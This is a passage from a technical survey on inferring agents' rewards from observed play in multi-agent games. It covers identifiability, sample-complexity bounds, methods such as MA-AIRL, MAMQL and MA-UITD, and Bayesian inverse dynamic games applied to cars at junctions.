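Even so, noise rules out the strange solutions to the stag hunt. In Freihaut and Ramponi's example, each hunter gets 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare and 0 otherwise. One hunter has β = 0.5 and chooses stag 78% of the time, while the other has β = 1 and chooses it 89% of the time. If the observer knows both values of β and knows that the hunters have the same payoffs, the two frequencies give two equations. Solving them shows that hunting stag is worth 3 more than hunting hare when the other hunts stag, and 1 less when the other hunts hare. The four payoffs remain unknown, but these differences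 are enough to recover both of the game's original equilibria. If the hunters were equally reliable, with the same β and identical behavior, the observer would have only one equation for the two differences.

Freihaut and Ramponi treat the quantal response equilibrium as unique, as do Villin and Dimitrakakis. It is unique in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and in any game with enough noise. The junction, however, has several equilibria once β exceeds 4. The formula above still holds there because it uses the policies the observer saw. But someone who uses the recovered reward to predict behaviour also has to work out which equilibrium the agents will play.

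### Zero-sum games between two players

Suppose that in the heads-and-tails game Column lost whatever Row gained. Both players would then play heads with probability 1/(1 + x) in the Nash equilibrium, so each player's behaviour would reveal x. A zero-sum game has only one unknown payoff table, and both players' choices provide information about it. The strongest identification results apply only to two-player zero-sum games.

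A single payoff table can still have too many entries to infer. With m actions for one player and n for the other, there are m × n payoffs, but quantal response gives only m + n − 2 equations. If each player has ten actions, there are 100 payoffs and 18 equations. Freihaut and Ramponi show that the reward can be recovered, up to an added constant, if it is the sum of a part that depends only on one player's action and a part that depends only on the other's. The heads-and-tails game doesn't meet this condition, because its payoffs depend on whether the two actions match.

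*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* uses a more flexible restriction. Each pair of actions has d known features, φ(a, b), and its payoff is a weighted sum of them, φ(a, b) · θ. For player 1, comparing any action a with a reference action 1 gives an equation that is linear in the weights θ:

[average over b of φ(a, b) − φ(1, b)] · θ = (1/β) log(π₁(a) / π₁(1))

Player 2's choices give similar equations with the sign reversed. If β is known, the weights are unique exactly when the matrix of averaged feature differences has rank d, meaning that d of the equations are independent. The method estimates both policies from the observed frequencies and then fits θ by least squares.

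Having at least d equations is not enough, because some may be redundant. One simulation with six actions per player and six payoff features had ten equations, but the rank condition failed. As the sample grew from 1,000 to a million plays, the behaviour predicted from the estimated payoffs converged to the true behaviour, but the estimated payoffs did not converge to the true payoffs.

In a Markov game with a fixed number of steps, the same equations first give the value Q of each pair of actions. The observer then subtracts the expected value of later steps to get the immediate reward. The reward at one step is unique only if the rank condition holds at that step and every later one, so if the condition fails at one step, the rewards at that step and all earlier ones are ambiguous. In a simulated game with four states, five actions per player and six steps, increasing the sample from 10,000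 to 100,000 cut the error in predicted behaviour from 0.0071 to 0.0024, but cut the error in the reward only from 2.46 to 1.44. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right reward.

All of this requires a value for β. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) infers β along with the rewards, assuming that both players have the same β. This is difficult because behaviour depends only on the product of β and the payoffs. Doubling every payoff and halving β leaves behaviour unchanged, so careless players with a lot at stake behave exactly like careful players with little at stake.

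Virk and colleagues resolve this by assuming that the observer knows the overall size of the payoffs, measured as the length of the vector θ. Least squares gives the product βθ, and dividing its length by the known length of θ gives β. The pair (θ, β) is unique exactly when the rank condition holds and the players do not choose uniformly at random. The heads-and-tails game works similarly, although it is not zero-sum. Column's prize is known to be 1, so the observer can calculate β from Column's choices and then use it to find x. If Column's prize were really 2, the observer would have to halve the estimate of β, and the estimate of x would rise from 4 to about 6.4.

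In simulations with ten actions per player, five features and 10,000 plays, the true β was 0.5 and θ had length 1. The average errors in θ were:

| Assumption about β | Error in θ |
|---|---|
| Unknown, estimated from play | 0.12 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.14 |
| 1 (too high) | 0.50 |
| 0.25 (too low) | 1.04 |

The large errors are almost entirely errors of scale. Assuming twice the true β halves every inferred payoff, and assuming half the true β doubles it. The method did as well when it estimated β as when it was given β, but in that case it was given the true length of θ. With the wrong length, it still recovers the relative weights of the features, which show which features matter most to the players but not how reliably the players choose.

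### How much behaviour an observer needs

These results assume that the players' exact policies are known, but a real observer has only a limited record of their actions. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) show in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* that for exact Nash equilibria of two-player games, no fixed number of observations is always enough to estimate the feasible set accurately. Suppose the second driver at the junction always yields. If the first driver always goes, going must be worth at least as much to that driver as yielding. If the first driver yields once in a million encounters, the two must be worth exactly the same, because an exact equilibrium allows randomising only between equally good actions. The two feasible sets are far apart, but a thousand encounters would almost certainly look the same in both cases. The same problem arises with any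 longer record if the first driver yields rarely enough.

Barbara and colleagues give two ways to handle very rare actions. The observer can assume that every action a player ever uses has probability at least p_min, or can allow approximate equilibria, in which no player could gain more than α by changing strategy, so that very rare actions hardly affect the feasible set. In both cases, the observer can estimate the feasible set by counting how often each action occurs and keeping every payoff table for which those frequencies are an equilibrium.

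The table below compares how many samples guarantee an error of at most ε, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. S is the number of states, and A₁ and A₂ are the numbers of actions available to players 1 and 2.

| Result | Agents | Assumed behaviour | Samples | What ε measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freihaut and Ramponi | Any number | Nash, no randomness | S × A₁ × … × Aₙ / ε² | What an agent could still gain by deviating |
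| Freihaut and Ramponi | Two | Quantal response | S × A₁ × A₂ / (ε² p_min⁴) | What an agent could still gain by deviating |
| Barbara and colleagues | Two, one-shot game | Exact Nash, A actions each | 1/p_min + A/ε² | Distance between true and estimated feasible sets |
| Barbara and colleagues | Two, one-shot game | Nash to within α, A actions each | A/(ε² α) | Distance between true and estimated feasible sets |
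| *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* | Two, zero-sum one-shot game | Quantal response, β known | (A₁² + A₂²)/ε² | Error in the payoff table |
| Virk and colleagues | Two, zero-sum one-shot game | Quantal response, β unknown | (A₁ + A₂)/ε² | Error in θ and in 1/β |

In every row, halving the error takes about four times as much data once ε is small. Only the bound in the first row covers more than two agents, and it grows exponentially with their number. With four actions each, two agents have 16 joint actions and five agents have 1,024. Freihaut and Ramponi also assume that the observer can sample any state and joint action at will, including ones the agents would never reach. Their quantal response bound is sensitive to rare actions, since halving p_min multiplies it by 16. These are upper bounds, so a better method might need less data. Barbara and colleagues prove matching lower bounds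 for small ε, so no method can improve on their rates in the worst case.

Every row also assumes that no agent changes its policy during the record. Barbara and colleagues leave open the case where the agents are still learning the game.

### Watching the same agents in different company

Villin and Dimitrakakis obtain an identification result for any number of agents by changing who plays with whom. They assume that each agent has an intrinsic reward r_i, which depends on the state and its own action, and a level of altruism λ_i:

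R_i(s, a) = r_i(s, a_i) + (λ_i / (n − 1)) Σ r_k(s, a_k)

The sum runs over the other n − 1 agents. A selfish agent has λ = 0. An agent with λ = 1 gives the others' average reward as much weight as its own, and one with λ = −1 gives as much weight to reducing that average as to increasing its own reward.

Watching a single group leaves the intrinsic rewards ambiguous even if the observer knows every λ and β, because potential shaping remains possible, as it does for one agent. An agent's companions are part of its environment, so moving it to another group reduces the ambiguity in much the same way as Cao and colleagues' change of environment. If the observer sees each agent in two groups whose members affect the course of the game in sufficiently different ways, the observed policies determine each λ exactly and each intrinsic reward up to a constant. Adjusting the other agents' rewards could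 offset a wrong λ in one group, but the same adjustment would fail in the other. For groups of n, n + 1 agents are enough, and in the best case the observer needs only three groups.

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested this on random three-player games with 512 states, using 200 recorded runs. When all the runs came from one group, their best method estimated altruism with an error of 0.35, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. When they divided the same number of runs among the four possible groups of three from a pool of four agents, the error fell to 0.024.

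Villin and Dimitrakakis also simulated a kitchen with three slightly antisocial chefs, two of whom worked each shift. The chefs could pass each other ingredients or block the cooking pot. The error in the inferred intrinsic rewards was 0.225 when 1,000 recorded runs came from a single pair, and 0.016 when the runs covered all three pairs. They then used the inferred rewards to build an artificial partner with an adjustable level of altruism, and measured how far a chef's results with this partner differed from those with a partner that knew the true rewards. Observing all three pairs instead of one reduced this difference from 0.33 to 0.025.

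The identification result requires policies that stay fixed within each group. Agents that were still learning about each other would change their behaviour, so Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that the agents already know one another's intrinsic rewards.

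## Recovering every agent's reward from outside the interaction

Several algorithms infer every agent's reward from recordings of the agents' joint behaviour. Sriraam Natarajan and colleagues published an early one in 2010, but it does not model how the agents interfere with one another, as Lin, Adams and Beling (2018) point out in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*. In 2012 Reddy and colleagues assumed that the agents play a Nash equilibrium and inferred the rewards one agent at a time. Their method applies only if no agent's reward depends on what the others do.

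Lin and colleagues had already developed a Bayesian method for two-player zero-sum games. It does not extend to other games because these can have several equilibria, which makes it unclear how probable the observed behaviour is under a candidate reward. They therefore split the general case into five problems, each with its own solution concept. In one, the players maximise their total reward, like a basketball team whose players care only about the team's score. In another, the players compete but their interests are not exactly opposed, like two power suppliers in a local market. The observer has to know in advance which concept applies, because the players' actions do not reveal it.

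### One single-agent problem per agent

Sometimes an observer can ignore the game. Lin and colleagues give the example of a stock market with so many traders that their individual actions largely cancel out, so each trader can treat the rest as a random environment. But when a few large traders dominate, each has to consider what the others might do.

Even then, as Freihaut and Ramponi's formula showed, the observer can treat the other agents as an environment while their policies stay fixed. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this fact to split a game with N agents into N single-agent problems:

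1. Estimate every agent's policy from the recordings, for example by training a neural network to predict its action in each state.
2. Choose one agent, i, and hold the others' policies fixed. Averaging over their actions a_−i gives an ordinary Markov decision process for agent i:

T_i(s′ | s, a_i) = average over a_−i of T(s′ | s, a_i, a_−i)

R̄_i(s, a_i) = average over a_−i of R_i(s, a_i, a_−i)

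3. Run a single-agent IRL method on agent i's recorded actions in this process.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other agent.

The whole game may have any number of equilibria, and the observer does not have to compute any of them. When each agent has four actions, inferring one agent's rewards involves only four unknowns per state, whether there are two agents or five.

Fu and colleagues proved that if the single-agent method is accurate to within ε, the recorded behaviour is an equilibrium of the inferred rewards to within ε. Accuracy here means that a policy optimal for the inferred reward earns within ε of what the recorded policy earns, whichever reward in the allowed class is the true one. In one-shot games, a second guarantee covers new behaviour. If the recorded agents were in equilibrium and each agent now optimises its inferred reward against the others' recorded policies, no agent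 could gain more than 2Nε in true reward by deviating from the result. This guarantee does not extend to most Markov games, where a small change in one agent's policy can lead the others into different states.

Mistakes in step 1 add a further error of at most:

2 × r_max × N × c / (1 − γ)²

Here r_max is the largest possible reward and c is the largest error in any estimated policy. With r_max = 1, γ = 0.95 and c = 0.001, the bound is 1.6 for two agents and 8 for ten, compared with a maximum total reward of 20 per agent. The bound grows only linearly with the number of agents, but in long games it is large even for two.

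The method worked reasonably well in Keep-Away, a Markov game that the stronger guarantee doesn't cover. In this pursuit game, one agent tries to reach a landmark while an adversary pushes it away. With the learned policies, neither agent could gain more than about 0.07 by deviating, compared with 0.01 for the original experts and 41 for random policies. However, the first agent scored −6.5, noticeably worse than the expert's −3.8.

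The reduction still recovers only an average reward. Fu and colleagues applied the method to a game of Chicken in which the first driver always yields and the second always goes. Under the inferred rewards, the first driver prefers yielding by 0.5 and the second prefers going by 0.5, whatever the other driver does. These rewards reproduce the recorded behaviour exactly. But if someone who always yields replaced the second driver, the first driver would still yield under these rewards, whereas a real driver would go.

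An observer who knows the form of the reward can avoid this problem. Fu and colleagues simulated auctions with four bidders, each of whom draws a private valuation of the item from a distribution with its own average. A bidder who wins gains the valuation minus the price, so the only unknown is the average valuation. The estimates came close to the true averages in three types of auction. Fu and colleagues then lowered the other three bidders' average valuations by 1 and measured how well the first bidder would do in a first-price auction with each kind of inferred reward:

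| What guides the first bidder | Payoff against the original bidders | Payoff against the new bidders |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Inferred reward with one unknown valuation | 0.252 | 0.458 |
| Inferred reward in the form of a neural network | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| A copy of the original bidding strategy | 0.208 | 0.386 |

The neural network could represent almost any reward, and it did no better against new bidders than copying did. Adding agents is therefore easy if the observer only wants to explain how a particular group behaves together. Predicting how its members will behave with other agents requires either a restricted form of reward or recordings of several groups, as in Villin and Dimitrakakis's experiments.

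### Agents who respond to each other's actual choices

A method based on Nash equilibrium has trouble with agents who make mistakes. In *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) propose a method called MA-AIRL that uses a different solution concept. They define it through an imaginary process in which agents take turns revising their actions. Each agent applies the noisy-choice rule to its own reward, holding the others' current actions fixed. As the agents keep revising, the frequency of each joint action settles to a fixed value. These long-run frequencies are the *logistic stochastic best response equilibrium*. In a sequential game, the same process takes place in every state, but agents use the value of an action instead of its immediate reward.

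Yu and colleagues' equilibrium differs at the junction from a quantal response equilibrium, where each driver responds to the other's average behaviour and the two choose independently. With β = 1, independent drivers collide 25% of the time. In Yu and colleagues' equilibrium they collide 19% of the time, because a driver who sees the other going is more likely to yield. With β = 10, the junction has several quantal response equilibria but only one of Yu and colleagues' kind. In that equilibrium, exactly one car goes in 99% of encounters, and either car is equally likely to be the one that goes.

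Ideally, the observer would look for the rewards that make the recorded joint actions most probable. The long-run frequencies usually have no formula, so Yu and colleagues maximise a *pseudolikelihood* instead, which multiplies together each agent's probability of acting as it did, given what the others actually did. In logarithms, this is:

Σ over recorded steps Σ over agents log P(a_i | a_−i, s; R_i)

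Suppose the first driver goes and the second yields, with β = 1. The true probability of this outcome is 0.31, while the pseudolikelihood is 0.62 × 0.62 ≈ 0.39. Yu and colleagues proved that, with enough recordings, the pseudolikelihood still has a solution that approaches the true likelihood's. Each term of the pseudolikelihood contains only one agent's reward, so the problem again separates into one part per agent.

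In a long game, even these conditional probabilities involve a sum over every possible future. MA-AIRL estimates them by training two networks for each agent. A policy network generates behaviour, and a classifier learns to distinguish it from the recordings. The classifier calculates the probability that an action came from the recordings as:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + q(a_i | s))

Here q is the probability that the policy network gives to the action, and f is a learned score. Training alternates between improving the classifier and making the policy's behaviour harder to distinguish. The score has the form f = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s), where h absorbs potential shaping and g estimates the reward.

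Yu and colleagues tested MA-AIRL with 200 recorded episodes per task. When three agents had to spread out over three landmarks, the learned policies scored −47.5, compared with −43.2 for the experts and −391 for random behaviour. An earlier imitation method, MA-GAIL, scored −52.8. In a two-agent version of Keep-Away, the rewards inferred by MA-AIRL had an average correlation of 0.69 with the true rewards, compared with 0.45 for the scores from MA-GAIL's classifier.

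### Averaging over the other agents' choices

Agents who move simultaneously cannot see the others' choices, so each can respond only to the value of its own action averaged over what the others are likely to do. Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, learn this average directly. Their method, MAMQL, gives each agent a *marginalised critic*:

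Q̄_i(s, a_i) = average over a_−i of Q_i(s, a_i, a_−i)

The noisy-choice rule turns the critic into a policy, so MAMQL needs neither a classifier nor a separate policy network. MAMQL fits the critic to the recordings with a single-agent method, then subtracts the expected value of later steps to get the average reward. Freihaut and Ramponi's formula implies that many reward functions have the same average. Another network selects one of them, and the result depends partly on how the designer restricts that network.

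The critic needs one value for each of the agent's own actions, however many other agents there are. An exact average over the next state would take much more computation, because with n agents and A actions per agent it involves A^(n−1) combinations of the others' actions. Haynam and colleagues instead use the single next state in the recording, an approximation that improves as the learned policies get closer to the recorded ones.

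The experiments on MAMQL used three tasks. In Gems, two agents can each collect gems of their own colour for 1 point or cooperate to collect a shared gem for 6. In Overcooked, two cooks prepare and deliver soup. In the third, four cars cross an intersection, earning 2 points for arriving and losing 4 for a collision.

| Task | Agents | Expert | MAMQL | MA-AIRL | Copying each agent separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
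| Gems (score per agent) | 2 | 14.42 | 13.05 | 2.04 | 4.45 |
| Overcooked | 2 | 24.3 | 13.23 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Intersection | 4 | 1.72 | 1.71 | −1.62 | −0.14 |

MAMQL also needed only 4,000 to 13,000 practice episodes, while MA-AIRL needed about 100,000. But which method scores higher depends on the task. In one *MA-UITD* test, where two agents had to cover two landmarks, MA-AIRL scored −22.1, close to the expert's −21.6, while MAMQL scored −28.1. The experts in all these comparisons were computer programs, and Haynam and colleagues caution that people may have biases that the noisy-choice rule cannot represent.

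### Working from recordings alone

MA-AIRL and MAMQL both train in a simulator. Nobody has an accurate simulator of two mice, so *MA-UITD* uses only recordings. It assumes that each agent's reward is a weighted sum of features of the state it reaches, r_i(s) = Φ(s) · w_i, where the agents share the features Φ but each has its own weights w_i. The method then learns the total of each feature that an agent can expect after taking an action, averaged over the others' likely actions. These expected totals, Ψ_i, are called successor features, and multiplying them by the agent's weights gives the value of the action.

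Training alternates between two steps. The first adjusts Ψ_i and w_i so that each recorded action has a higher value than randomly chosen alternatives. The second makes the expected totals consistent from one moment to the next:

Ψ_i(s, a_i) ≈ Φ(s′) + γ Ψ_i(s′, a′_i)

Here s′ is the next recorded state and a′_i is the agent's next recorded action. The other agents' actions have already influenced s′, so averaging over many recorded steps accounts for them without a separate model of their behaviour.

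On the two-landmark task, the method scored −21.8, better than both MAMQL and MA-AIRL. It also works with continuous actions, though less consistently. The inferred rewards correlated at 0.83 with the true ones in a cooperative task, but at only 0.34 for the adversary in a competitive one.

The animal recordings came from five pairs of mice that had to go to the same place to get a reward. In each pair, one mouse had become the leader and the other the follower. The leader's inferred reward depended mainly on its own position, while the follower's rose steeply near its partner. This fits the idea that the follower wants to stay near the leader. However, the inferred reward was defined using only the two positions and the distance between them, so the method could not have found any other motive.

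*MA-UITD* tests only two-agent interactions and leaves larger groups to future work. Averaging over the other agents keeps the number of learned values manageable, but nobody has yet shown that the inferred rewards stay accurate as the group grows.

### Inferring goals from continuous motion

Cars and robots move continuously and plan whole trajectories. Researchers in robotics describe them with a *dynamic game*, in which each agent chooses a trajectory to minimise its own cost and that cost depends on the others' trajectories. An *inverse* dynamic game infers the unknown parameters of the costs. In Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, two cars approach an intersection, and each has the cost:

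J_i = Σ { (distance to goal)² + 0.1 × (control effort)² + 400 × max(0, d_min − gap)³ }

The sum runs over the planning period, and the last term penalises coming within d_min of the other car. One car is a robot that does not know whether the other driver will turn left or go straight, so the unknown θ is the position of the other driver's goal.

The usual approach is maximum likelihood subject to equilibrium constraints. It looks for the θ that makes the observed motion most probable, on the condition that the trajectories form a Nash equilibrium of the game with that θ:

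1. Start with a guess for θ.
2. Solve the game, which means finding trajectories where neither driver can reduce their own cost by a small change.
3. Compare these trajectories with the observed motion.
4. Calculate how the equilibrium would shift if θ changed slightly, and move θ in the direction that improves the fit.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the fit stops improving.

The method can use noisy and incomplete observations, but it returns only one estimate of θ. Before the other car reaches the intersection, a driver who will turn left moves in nearly the same way as one who will go straight, so many values of θ fit equally well and the estimate depends on where the search started. In one of Jain and colleagues' simulations, the robot inferred that the other driver was going straight and committed to passing. When the other car turned left, the robot could no longer avoid a collision.

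A Bayesian method gives every plausible goal a probability. The prior is usually unknown, and an exact calculation would require solving the game for a huge number of possible goals. Jain and colleagues approximate this calculation with two neural networks. The first converts the observed motion into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, and the second converts samples from that distribution into possible goals. During training, a game solver computes the trajectories that each goal would produce, and the networks are adjusted until these trajectories match the recordings. The recordings don't have to be labeled with the drivers' true goals. After training, drawing possible goals no longer requires solving a game, so the robot can draw 1,000 of them in about 7 milliseconds.

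In 1,500 simulated encounters, Jain and colleagues counted a collision whenever the cars came closer together than they ever did when the robot knew the other driver's goal. The table gives the collision rates for encounters in which the other driver turned left:

| How the robot estimates the goal | Other car arrives first | Robot arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, plans for the whole distribution | 0.0% | 0.9% |
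| Bayesian, plans for the most probable goal | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Maximum likelihood | 17.1% | 7.6% |
| Random draw from the prior, ignoring the other car's motion | 17.8% | 7.6% |

Using maximum likelihood was hardly safer than ignoring the other car's motion. Most of the improvement came from the Bayesian estimate, and planning for several possible goals reduced the risk further.

Some objectives cannot be inferred from the observed behavior, however good the method is. Jain and colleagues simulated two cars on a single-lane road, where the car behind may want to go faster but cannot overtake. Their estimate of the rear driver's preferred speed was precise when the front car was faster, but stayed nearly as uncertain as the prior when the front car was slower. To learn the blocked driver's preference, an observer would have to wait for the road to clear or find another source of information.

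Larger groups also make the problem harder. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning*, compared a maximum likelihood method with their own on a task where agents swap positions. In their method, a neural network estimates the weight each agent gives to reaching its goal, keeping its distance, staying in lane and saving effort. The agents then respond to the current situation instead of committing to whole trajectories, and stay closer to a reference policy when others are near. The table shows the results of 50 trials for each group size. Position error is the average distance between the true trajectories and those produced by the inferred costs.

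| Agents | Position error, maximum likelihood | Collisions, maximum likelihood | Position error, Liu and colleagues | Collisions, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 4 | 7.25 | 6 | 3.21 | 2 |
| 20 | 32.44 | 15 | 18.63 | 4 |

The two methods perform equally well with two agents, and both get much worse with four. The position error combines errors in the inferred costs with errors in solving the game, so it does not show how much harder the inference alone becomes.

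### What the agents must already know

Most of these methods rely on each agent predicting the others' behaviour correctly, which agents with long experience of each other may be able to do. An inverse dynamic game relies on agents knowing each other's costs and working out the same equilibrium, even if they are strangers. In Jain and colleagues' simulations, the program driving the other car had access to the robot's goal, so the collision rates do not show what would happen with a driver who was still guessing it.

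A few methods relax this assumption. The bidders in Fu and colleagues' auctions know only how likely each of the others' valuations is, but they bid once and cannot learn more. The method in *MA-UITD* represents an agent's prediction of the others' behaviour separately from its reward, so the prediction could in principle be wrong. However, the method sets the prediction equal to the others' recorded behaviour and leaves inferring beliefs and rewards together to future work. Khan and colleagues' method for level-2 inverse games goes further by estimating what each agent believes about the others' objectives. A 2023 method called MIRL-ToM models agents who infer one another's rewards as they interact.

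## The error of assuming that the others already know your objective

Suppose a driver wants to infer another driver's objective. She has to decide what he believes about hers. The simplest assumption is that he already knows it. She can then treat every movement of his car as a response to her real intentions, so his objective is the only one left to infer. This is the expert assumption, and Chen and colleagues describe it as common in research on robots that interact with people. It is false when both drivers are inferring each other's objectives, because he is still guessing hers.

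In *How Shall I Drive?*, Ren, Elliott and colleagues (2019) argue that a self-driving car cannot interpret a person's driving without considering what that person understands about the car. They cite a 2018 claim against General Motors by a motorcyclist who collided with a self-driving Chevrolet Bolt and alleged that it had swerved into his path. They blame the collision on the car's poor understanding of his intentions, although the allegation alone does not show what the car assumed about him.

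### A worked example

The following game is an illustration and does not come from the literature. Two neighbours each decide how many hours to spend on their front gardens this week. Neighbour i chooses a_i to minimise:

(a_i − θ_i − k a_j)²

Here θ_i is the number of hours this neighbour would work if the other did nothing, and k measures how much each wants to keep up with the other. Let k = 0.5 and θ = 1 for both neighbours. Neither knows the other's θ, and each starts by estimating it as 0.

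If both knew everything, each would work 2 hours, because 2 = 1 + 0.5 × 2. As it is, each finds the equilibrium of the game they think they are playing. If b_i is neighbour i's estimate of the other's θ, this gives:

a_i = (θ_i + k b_i) / (1 − k²)

With b = 0, each works 1/0.75 = 4/3 hours. The first neighbour then asks which value of θ₂ would explain the second neighbour's 4/3 hours:

- Under the expert assumption, the second neighbour knows that θ₁ = 1. Then 4/3 = (θ₂ + 0.5)/0.75, so θ₂ = 0.5.
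- If the first neighbour allows for the second's estimate still being 0, then 4/3 = θ₂/0.75, so θ₂ = 1, which is the truth.

The expert assumption explains part of the second neighbour's work as an effort to keep up with a keen gardener, when she had no idea that the first neighbour was keen. In general, the first neighbour's estimate is:

estimate of θ₂ = θ₂ + k × (b₂ − b̃₂)

Here b₂ is what the second neighbour believes about θ₁, and b̃₂ is what the first neighbour supposes she believes. The expert assumption sets b̃₂ equal to θ₁. Assuming that she doesn't know θ₁ can cause the same kind of error. If the second neighbour had known that θ₁ = 1, she would have worked 2 hours, and a first neighbour who thought her estimate of θ₁ was 0 would have inferred θ₂ = 1.5.

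### When the error fades and when it lasts

Suppose both neighbours make the expert assumption every week. If they use only the latest action, each one's error is k times the other's error from the week before, so the error halves every week. If they average the values inferred from all the weeks, the early mistakes stay in the average and the error shrinks much more slowly. The table shows each neighbour's estimate of the other's θ, whose true value is 1.

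| Weeks observed | Estimate from the latest action | Estimate averaged over all weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The error falls below 0.01 after 7 weeks using only the latest action, but after more than 3,000 weeks with averaging. Averaging is slower here because it includes old actions, which the neighbour chose when she knew less than she does now. It is normally sensible because it reduces the effect of random noise.

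The error does little harm in a long interaction where the agents often update their estimates. The quantity each neighbour is minimising totals 0.148 under the expert assumption and 0.111 without it. Both totals include 0.111 from the first week, before either neighbour had seen the other act. But a short interaction may end before the estimates improve, and at a junction a single wrong decision can cause a crash.

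The error also lasts longer when the agents affect each other strongly. With k = 0.9, the error takes 44 weeks to fall below 0.01, even if the estimate uses only the latest action. If the second neighbour never updates her estimate, the first neighbour's estimate stays at 0.5 permanently. If k is −0.5, so that each wants to do less when the other does more, the first estimate is 1.5 and later ones alternate between too low and too high.

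In one of the five-second encounters that Soltanian and Zhang (2025) simulated, a human and an autopilot share control of a lunar lander. The human sets its angle and knows only the horizontal position of the landing site, while the autopilot sets the thrust and knows only the vertical position. When each assumed that the other knew both positions, their estimates overshot and remained biased, and the lander landed in the wrong place.

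In another simulation, a car tried to merge into a lane already occupied by a more aggressive driver. The cars collided when each assumed that the other already knew how aggressive it was. With full knowledge, the merging car yielded. Soltanian and Zhang chose starting conditions that produced this contrast, and they acknowledge that the expert assumption does not always cause a collision. Their junction simulation better indicates how often it does. In 300 encounters between cars with randomly drawn levels of aggressiveness, there were 12 collisions under the expert assumption, four with N-PACE (a method in which each car treats the other as a learner), and none with full knowledge.

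In the 2026 version of the paper, Soltanian and Zhang argue that the bias is structural and persists throughout the interaction, because the false assumption is part of the inference rule. The garden example suggests that, although the rule stays wrong, the error it causes can fade if the other agent is learning and old observations lose their weight. Five seconds may be too short for that, and the simulated agents used a Bayesian update, which normally keeps giving weight to earlier observations.

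### Two estimates from the same belief

Chen and colleagues compare two ways for a driver to use what both drivers have seen. In their model, both drivers start with the same prior and watch the same movements, so they share a belief about the pair of private parameters. The table below gives an invented example of such a belief partway through an encounter.

| | Second driver non-aggressive | Second driver aggressive |
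|---|---|---|
| First driver non-aggressive | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| First driver aggressive | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Suppose the first driver is in fact aggressive. A *non-empathetic* driver makes the expert assumption and looks only at the row that matches her own type. There, the second driver is non-aggressive with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. An *empathetic* driver looks for the most probable pair in the whole table, which is a non-aggressive first driver and an aggressive second one. She knows that this is wrong about herself, but it tells her what the other driver probably believes about her. She therefore concludes that the second driver is aggressive. In symbols, where θ₁* is the first driver's true parameter:

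- non-empathetic estimate: the θ₂ that maximises P(θ₂ | θ₁ = θ₁*, observations)
- empathetic estimate: the θ₂ in the pair (θ₁, θ₂) that maximises P(θ₁, θ₂ | observations)

Both kinds of driver then plan using their own true parameter and their estimate of the other driver's. If they planned using only the shared belief, a driver's real objective would have no effect on how she drove.

Chen and colleagues tested the two estimates in their simulated junction, where both cars approach at 18 metres per second. The drivers were either both aggressive or both non-aggressive. Their shared prior gave each driver an 80% chance of being one type, which could be right or wrong. The researchers measured the drivers' combined reward, which falls sharply in a collision.

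When the prior was wrong, empathetic pairs earned more and collided less from some starting positions. Non-empathetic drivers never chose the policy that matched the true types. Empathetic drivers tended to choose it when they were behind the other car, perhaps because the leading car's acceleration reveals more about its driver. When the prior was right, empathy made no significant difference. This fits the garden example, where the expert assumption causes no error if the other agent's belief about you is already correct.

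Chen and colleagues hypothesized only that empathy would do better from some starting positions, so their result does not show how large the benefit is on average. They also tested only pairs in which both drivers had the same type and used the same kind of estimate, and an empathetic driver might fare differently against a non-empathetic one.

Empathy requires more computation. Chen and colleagues' drivers differ in both aggressiveness and how reliably they choose, which gives four types per driver. An empathetic driver has to consider all 16 pairs of types, while a non-empathetic driver considers only the four that pair her own type with each possible type of the other driver.

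### When inference is worth its cost

Updating a belief about another driver takes a lot of computation because it means solving a game for every candidate pair of objectives. In *When Shall I Estimate Your Intent?* (2022), Amatya, Ghimire and colleagues asked whether a car has to do this at every step. They expected an update to be worthwhile only if the current estimate did not explain the other car's behaviour, or if a better estimate would improve the car's plan.

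Updating beliefs less often did not work well in a preliminary test that ASU RISE Lab describes on the project's code page. A non-aggressive self-driving car that updated its beliefs only at every third step met an aggressive human driver two metres from a junction. With empathetic inference, the self-driving car took a long time to identify the human's objective, but it slowed down. With non-empathetic inference, it never identified the objective and kept its speed.

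Amatya and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train the self-driving car to decide at each step whether to update. The reward penalised poor outcomes for both cars and subtracted a fixed amount for every update. The trained car drove as safely as one that updated at every step and, according to the paper's abstract, needed 59% less computation for updates. Average computing time per step fell from 4.87 to 2.85 seconds, which is still far too slow for a car in traffic.

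The results were less reassuring when the cars started closer to the junction and the self-driving car had noisy measurements of the other car's position. It updated at every step without noise, at only 16% of steps with moderate noise, and at 81% with the most noise. The collision rate was 10% without noise and 13–15% with it. A car with poor measurements may therefore skip updates it needs, or make many that do not help.

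### Inferring what each agent believes

An outside observer can make a similar mistake by assuming that the agents know one another's objectives. In the first week of the garden example, each neighbour worked 4/3 hours. An observer who knows k and makes this assumption will infer that θ = 2/3 for each, which fits their behaviour perfectly but is wrong. The observer will also predict that they will keep working 4/3 hours, when they will actually work closer to 2 as they learn about each other.

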